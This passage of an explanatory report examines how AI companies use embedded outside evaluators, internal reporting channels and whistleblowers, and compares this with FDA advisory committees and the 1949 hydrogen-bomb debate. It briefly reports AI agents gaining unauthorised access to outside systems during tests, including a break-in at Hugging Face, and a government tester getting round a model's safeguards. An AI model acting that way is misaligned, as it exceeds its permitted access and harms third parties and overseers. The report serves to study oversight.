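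| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A single training run, with a wider study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

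Under its publication terms, Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove material just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo has less freedom to publish what staff tell it. If an engineer says that a test was badly designed, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

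### Do OpenAI's terms meet the pledge?

Critics argue that no employee works under such restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff at all, and that none could read Slack, where employees discuss their work. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an employee would have to report anything awkward with the company's knowledge.

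Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. METR had asked to study internal incidents and survey misalignment more broadly, but got a narrower assignment. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, who had worked closely with outside evaluators, described the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

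OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The agreements plausibly do fulfill that pledge, but it is weaker than Altman's promise, and the critics are right about his promise, judging by the published terms. The agreements may still produce valuable findings. A second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which outsiders have hardly ever seen.

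### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge, though so far with only one organisation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

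Other evaluators have much less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Outside evaluators' independence is also in dispute. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. An evaluator with that much at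 stake might hesitate to write a damning report, even if no payment formally depends on it.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but its critics point to personal connections. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. This seems right, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

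### A conclusion without its argument

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's work for some time before it got an office at the company. One review covered Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic reasoned that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited kinds of misalignment.

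In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

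Why a model is safe matters when directors decide whether to deploy its successor. Good alignment and close monitoring may keep a more capable model safe too, but if the current model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, every improvement reduces the margin. A director who heard only that METR agreed with management about the risk would miss the most useful part of its advice, which is the reason the model is safe.

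METR's review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could judge the company's reasoning but could not easily find evidence the company had overlooked. The review also took place under older terms, which would have allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

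### What changed after METR's reviews

Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it delayed or restricted any model in response to the October review. METR's other work has had more visible effects, mostly on what Anthropic reported and investigated.

An earlier review was METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, which METR expected to see in the public version, but METR still found the support inadequate after taking those changes into account.

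Preparing to share transcripts with METR also led Anthropic's staff to find an incident they had missed, before METR had read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

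The third case may be the most important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

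METR may have affected the timing of this finding more than its conclusion. Anthropic said it based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It was also preparing its own analysis, and companies that are about to sell shares have a strong legal reason to disclose such findings. At the very least, a claim that the threshold was still far away would have been hard to defend after METR's review.

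### What gives outsiders leverage

Outsiders with access to a company's systems and staff can find things that management has not considered. AVERI, which a former head of policy research at OpenAI launched in January 2026, bases its four levels of assurance for AI audits on the view that credible audits need deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 supports this view. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had access to internal code and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its models, and that OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards. As far as is known, the ethics councils had no comparable access and could mostly judge a product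 only from management's description of it.

Outside experts' freedom to publish matters most when the company disagrees with them, because a chief executive who is the only reader of a report can ignore it with little consequence. But even when experts can publish, readers may have little evidence to examine. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose that this evidence had been redacted.

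Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious if speed is itself the danger. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop AI safety standards while relying on judgements whose basis is hidden. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so two competent evaluators could interpret the same evidence quite differently, and outsiders could not tell which was right.

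Advisers can influence a company by resigning if their departure would embarrass it. Axon had advertised its ethics board as a sign of responsibility, and news outlets around the world reported it when three-quarters of the board resigned. Anthropic would face similar embarrassment if METR left, because it relies mainly on METR to show that it is keeping Amodei's promise. But it is hard for advisers to threaten resignation over anything less than a major dispute. Advisers who leave also lose their access, and the company can replace them with someone more agreeable.

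None of these outsiders can block a release, including Britain's AISI, a government body with strong technical skills. AISI found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but the reviewers it approves only give advice.

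Giving embedded evaluators a veto would solve this problem, but it would probably also encourage companies to choose lenient evaluators or show them less. Companies currently choose their own evaluators, and with a veto in place, an unfavourable finding could cost them billions in delayed sales. A veto would make more sense if someone else appointed the evaluators and guaranteed their access.

### Do panels mainly lend companies credibility?

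Companies are fairly open about wanting the credibility that outside experts bring. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust in the company's evaluations and safeguards among the aims of inviting them. Critics suspect that this is often the main aim. From October 2025, OpenAI could point to a council of experts on wellbeing. The public learned only months later, from a newspaper, that the whole council had opposed one of the company's products. Until then, the council may have made OpenAI look more cautious than it was.

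Yet outsiders have changed products. Axon kept facial recognition off its body cameras for about six years, OpenAI repaired its monitoring after the summer pilot, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes security improvements the company made after American and British government testers found flaws. Some of this comes only from the companies, and METR and Redwood, for instance, had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Most of these changes also still let the company sell what it had planned to. When outsiders opposed a product that the chief executive had announced (adult mode) or was determined to announce (the armed drones), the company went ahead at first and retreated only under wider pressure.

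Lending a company credibility can be justified, because it also makes an adviser's departure or public disagreement more damaging to the company. The arrangement is unfair when the company can use an expert's name in public but keep the expert's objections private. A company that announces who sits on its panel could also publish how the panel voted on each product and what the company did next.

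## What can technical staff do when their advice is ignored?

Outside experts who resign from a company's panel usually have another job, but employees who keep objecting to a decision risk their pay, their shares and their access to the next model, often before anyone knows whether they are right. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to Sam Altman, citing the *New York Times* (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

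In October OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Staff probably designed those monitors with the incident in mind, so this was an easy test, but the result suggests the two employees had found a real weakness.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving (exit) or by trying to change it (voice). Voice is more effective when the organisation believes that the person might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics. Most of the options for technical staff are forms of voice. The table orders them by how far they go outside the chain of command.

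| Option | What it can achieve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | Leaves an objection where later reviewers can find it | Some goodwill, and managers can still ignore it |
| Direct appeal to directors | Reaches people who may be able to stop a release | The trust of the managers the employee went around |
| Anonymous report | Starts a review without naming its author | The chance to argue the case in person |
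| Disclosure to a regulator | Can bring legal powers to bear on the company | Months of waiting, legal advice and possibly a career |
| Collective petition | Shows that many colleagues share a concern | Precision, because everyone has to accept the wording |
| Public criticism | Reaches customers, investors and legislators | Colleagues' trust, and perhaps the job |
| Resignation | Withdraws the employee's work and frees them to speak | Pay, unvested shares and access to evidence |

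### Objecting inside the company

An employee who loses an argument can ask to have the objection included in the report that the decision-maker will read. This seldom changes the decision, because an executive who dismissed the objection in a meeting can also dismiss it on paper, but it may matter more later. The warnings about monitoring did not slow OpenAI's tests, but they gave members of Congress something specific to ask about after the break-in. A dissenting evaluator would do well to record a probability and the reasons for it, rather than just a general unease, so that people can later compare the estimate with what happened.

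Going straight to a director is a bigger step. Leopold Aschenbrenner did this before OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He worked on the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its main secrets. He shared it with colleagues and then, after a serious security incident, with a couple of directors. By his account, the company gave him a formal warning for this, and told him when it fired him that the memo was a major reason.

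OpenAI accused him of a leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It is hard to tell whether he was fired for the alleged leak or for raising concerns, because managers who resent an employee's appeal to the board may look harder for a breach of the rules, and may find a real one.

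### What happens to a report

In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees asked for anonymous channels to boards and regulators, as Whistleblowers Blog recounts. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Since then both OpenAI and Anthropic have published their reporting policies.

Anthropic's reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who report concerns, points out that this is not a general whistleblowing policy. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and the evaluators who work with Anthropic can apparently use it too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a role Anthropic gave in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder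 and its chief science officer. A complaint about a research decision could therefore go to one of the people who lead the research.

Version 2.2 of the scaling policy was in force when Anthropic published these reporting rules in December 2025. That version committed the company to investigating every reported breach but did not name an investigator, so the officer presumably investigated most cases. A report about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors. Otherwise, the directors heard about substantial cases and general trends in the officer's regular updates, so an employee with an urgent objection to a release could not count on any director hearing of it in time.

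Anthropic released a new version to its staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The new version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company's summary mentions no change in when directors hear of a report.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers a much wider range of concerns. Employees and contractors can report any good-faith worry that the company's technology might cause harm. A compliance team works with specialists to review whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or it may conclude that the decision went through the proper process. Under the policy, this review is "not considered a formal investigation", but reports of misconduct, including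 deliberate breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies, can lead to one. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two working days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Serious cases may go to the board's audit committee.

Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic and another at OpenAI each think a model is dangerous, even though management has followed every rule. The Anthropic evaluator has nothing to report under the published policy, and the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy left fewer firm commitments to breach. The OpenAI evaluator can report the concern, but the compliance team will mainly check how management made the decision, not whether it was right.

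AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the paper found that someone who disagrees with how their concern was resolved has no right of appeal and no direct route to the SSC. The policy also doesn't commit OpenAI to the quarterly reports to directors that California's SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may make them anyway.

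In research cited by AIWI, people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that reporting internally offers poor protection against retaliation. It does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because most employees probably complain inside the company first.

### The dismissals of October 2026

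OpenAI's policy lets employees take concerns to a government body without telling the company. This permission doesn't cover independent safety organisations, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. Both were at issue on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

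The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on preserving developers' ability to monitor models' chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and worked with colleagues on a similar proposal, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the version he shared.

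Korbak was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him partly through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired the researchers about a week later.

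On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's directors, the SSC, SAG and another advisory council. According to Financial Express, they denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, make sure people could still monitor its models, protect open discussion with outside safety groups, and set clear rules on how staff may work with such groups. Most of these requests were similar to advice they had been giving as employees.

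OpenAI replied the next day that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in the letter, and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with them about outside assessors and keeping models open to monitoring.

The reasons the researchers say they were given are not fully consistent. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, although talking to METR was his job. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and that she reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. A company spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access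 itself was not the problem. She also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach was. The three say they never got a written explanation. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, since they might have supported either side. The House Democrats asked the company what the researchers had shared and with whom, and gave it until 13 November to answer.

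In both this case and Aschenbrenner's, at least one of the people dismissed had taken a concern to a director, and OpenAI's accusation involved outside safety researchers. Mowshowitz considers this history a good reason to doubt the company. But staff who work on oversight have more reason than most to talk to outsiders, so even fair enforcement of confidentiality rules would catch more of them. AI developers also have secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. A written finding from an investigator independent of management would help at least the SSC tell enforcement from retaliation.

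Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other staff from speaking up. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear is reasonable if employees cannot tell which conversations are allowed. That fear could also weaken OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators, who rely on staff to explain what the documents leave out.

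### Appealing to regulators

A report to the right agency can give an employee legal protection that a report to a manager does not. AIWI cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. SB 53 gives some staff separate protection for reports about catastrophic AI risks.

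In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley then questioned Altman about the agreements in a letter to OpenAI (2024). The complaint concerned people's freedom to speak to regulators. A complaint about the safety of a particular model would be harder to fit into securities law.

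Former employees had more success with the state attorneys general. Fortune reported that in April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI staff, urged California and Delaware to block a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, citing discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The later agreements with the two states included the SSC's power to halt a release. Many other people had opposed the plan, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit. But they had appealed to officials who could block the restructuring and had months to act, whereas an employee who objects to next week's release has neither a comparable official to turn to nor that much time.

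### The petition to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous. By September there were more than 1,300. Wang guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

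This dissent was unusual because many bosses joined in. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that experts think companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them and a way to check that a slowdown is happening.

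Balesni's work shows how internal advice can turn into political advocacy. An engineer who warns OpenAI that a new design would hide a model's reasoning is advising on a decision the company can make. If the engineer proposes that all developers give up such designs, OpenAI's board can support the idea but cannot make other developers follow it. If governments would have to enforce the proposal, the engineer is campaigning for a public policy.

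The engineer's expertise covers less of the question at each step. Evaluators know a great deal about how quickly models are improving, but most know little more than other citizens about whether China would keep to an agreement. Officials can reasonably give their views a lot of weight on the first subject and much less on the second.

A petition is safer than criticising an employer alone, especially for people who sign anonymously, but it has to be vague enough for all the signatories to accept. The Decoder found wide disagreement in the signatories' comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult. The request is so vague that the US government could do almost anything on the subject and claim to have granted it.

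### Speaking out and resigning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a post on X that more than 100 million people saw. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first main stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

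Two of his former colleagues supported him publicly while staying at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, personally put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. People who criticise their current employer are persuasive because they have something to lose. However, their duty of confidentiality mostly limits them to general claims, which are of little use to a director deciding whether to deploy a particular model.

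Coxon's case involved more than ignored technical advice. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even this would make him feel complicit in the race. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to do so. Better tests or a more honest report to the board would therefore not have met his objection. He left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

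David Robinson had worked much closer to release decisions. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Someone in his position would know how test results became public documents, so his criticism deserves more weight than Coxon's on how the company treats advice. But a director would need examples to act on it, such as a case where management softened a finding, and a former employee may not be free to publish those.

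### Have departures changed decisions?

Coxon's resignation brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Within a week of Coxon's post, Dario Amodei called for slower development and promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Amodei had signed the July petition, so Coxon may have affected the timing of these promises more than their content. The companies' safety pauses were not initially a response to him, because both had already paused some evaluations over the summer, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) noted.

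Other departures have changed company policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and said he had given up shares to keep his freedom to criticise it. After a public outcry over its exit agreements, OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to disparage the company. No public evidence shows that a resignation has stopped or delayed the release of an AI model.

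Leaving can also make things worse. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get enough computing power. OpenAI closed the team within days, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

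Threatening to leave has been much more effective than leaving. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and many threatened to move to Microsoft. He was back within days. The staff were defending their chief executive, and no comparable share of a company's staff has threatened to leave over an unsafe release. But the episode supports Hirschman's view that people's objections carry more weight when they could leave. A few evaluators whom a company could not quickly replace might have a similar effect if they told management in advance which decision would make them resign.

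### Should safety staff stay?

On 8 October, the day the fired researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

People who leave can speak more freely, and the company loses their skills and reputation. Those who stay may overestimate their influence. Hirschman described officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government hoping to moderate it. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. A safety team that objects to every launch and never stops one could end up in the same position, while its existence reassures the public.

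However, someone who leaves cannot see the next model's test results or argue about them before a release. If only the most worried employees took Bengio's advice and left, less worried people would run the tests. Leaving also would not protect an employee from an AI catastrophe in the way that switching products protects a dissatisfied customer from a bad one.

The argument for leaving is strongest for people in jobs like Coxon's, which make models more capable and carry no recognised role in safety decisions. It is weaker for evaluators whose findings reach decision-makers, as the findings on GPT-6.1 Astra evidently did. A safety researcher whose reports nobody reads keeps their access by staying, but gains little else.

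People who stay and people who leave can also help each other. Coxon was shaken by METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in and resigned days after reading it. Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, had been on the team that worked with METR on that investigation and had pressed the company to give METR more access.

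## When have governments followed their scientific and military advisers?

AI developers have been taking safety advice on their models for only a few years, and much of what the public knows about it comes from disputes. Governments have relied on scientific committees since the 1940s and have published or declassified a good deal of their advice. This advice is easiest to study at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. Its advisers usually vote in public, so anyone can compare their votes with the agency's decisions.

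### Votes and decisions at the FDA

The FDA may consult a committee before it decides on a drug. Most members are outside doctors and scientists, and a few represent patients, consumers or industry. The committee's votes do not bind the agency. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, members voted on whether the agency should approve a new drug. They favoured approval at 149 meetings, opposed it at 66 and tied at four.

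| When the researchers checked | After a vote for approval | After a vote against approval | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | The FDA had approved 127 of 149 drugs (85%) | The FDA had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | 86% |
| 30 November 2022 | The FDA had approved 142 of 147 (97%) | The FDA had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) | 88% |

The lower row leaves out eight votes because a committee later voted again on the same drug.

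Overall agreement barely changed with time, but the disagreements reversed direction. After one year, 22 of the 30 disagreements were over drugs that a committee had supported but the FDA had not approved. By late 2022, 20 of the 25 were over drugs that a committee had opposed but the FDA had approved. Many of these approvals came years after the vote, when the company may have had new evidence. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. The FDA rarely asked a committee to reconsider a drug. Six drugs got a second vote after a committee had opposed them, and in each case the committee then supported the drug and the FDA approved it.

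An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), seems to contradict this one, probably because it followed each vote for only a year. It covered 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA tended to be less willing than its committees to approve products. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency disagreed with 22% of the study's 376 votes and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those disagreements. Daval and colleagues' figures show almost the same pattern at one year. BioWorld explains that the agency can also ask the company for more data and wait, while a committee has to vote on what it has seen.

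### Why agreement does not prove influence

The FDA and its committees agreed 86% of the time. They would have agreed about 55% of the time if they had decided at random, each approving as many new drugs as it actually did in the first year, so the agreement is not a coincidence. But agreement would also be high if both read the same clinical trials and drew the same conclusion. The FDA's own reviewers give committee members a briefing document before the vote, so some of the influence may run from the agency to its advisers. Daval and colleagues add that advisers may predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or that the agency may arrange a meeting to favour the decision it wants.

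The FDA adds temporary members to its advisory committees for particular meetings, which could let it choose people who will agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that temporary members made up half of the 1,315 participants. The majority of temporary members agreed with the FDA's decision at 87.5% of the 88 meetings, and the majority of permanent members did at 80.7%. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the study offers little support for the suspicion that the FDA chooses committee members to get the advice it wants.

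The FDA also chooses whether to hold a committee meeting, and it has been holding far fewer. Daval and colleagues counted 50 in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. The FDA agreed with its committees at a fairly steady rate throughout. An AI company could likewise report that its chief executive had accepted every recommendation from the safety committee, even if the company had consulted the committee about very few models.

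The agency's most notorious disagreement concerned Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of eleven committee members voted against it. The FDA approved it in June 2021, and several members resigned, according to *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The members had considered whether the trials showed that patients benefited, but the FDA approved the drug because it removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help. Officials had told the members at the meeting that the agency was not relying on that argument. Aaron Kesselheim, one of those who resigned, co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study. He therefore has a personal interest in how the FDA treats its committees, but the study's counts come from public records.

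Unlike a company board, the FDA judges other people's products and earns nothing from a drug's sales. A board hears advice about a product that its own company wants to sell, so an AI company's advisers are likely to be overruled more often than the FDA's. Companies could still copy the FDA's procedure, in which advisers answer a written question with a recorded vote. The public could then at least count how often a board disagreed with its advisers.

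### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin such a programme. The committee's chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

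None of the eight members at the General Advisory Committee's 1949 meeting supported a crash programme to build the super bomb. Six of them wrote in the committee's report that it "should never be produced", because it might become a weapon of genocide and because the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to deter an attack (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to hold back only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same.

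The committee kept its technical findings separate from these views, which members attached to the report as annexes. It estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. This was a good forecast, as the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, although the device depended on a design that nobody had thought of in 1949. The six members' forecast for the Soviet Union was worse. They thought the country might well not have such a weapon within ten years, but it tested its first thermonuclear bomb in 1953.

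The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, complained that scientists had no business recommending strategy, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The complaint was a little unfair, because nobody could advise on whether to begin an all-out effort without considering strategy. The commission also went beyond technical matters, and acknowledged this to President Harry Truman in a memorandum (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). It recommended against the bomb by three votes to two. One of the three, the physicist Henry Smyth, wrote that he was keenly aware of his lack of special competence on such questions, and asked for an early review of the decision in case he was wrong.

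The commission also warned Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the bomb and that a committee of Congress was about to take up the matter. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner in the minority, wrote to the president separately. In his letter, available from Atomic Archive as *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he pointed out that some of the advisory committee's members had recommended research on thermonuclear weapons in 1945.

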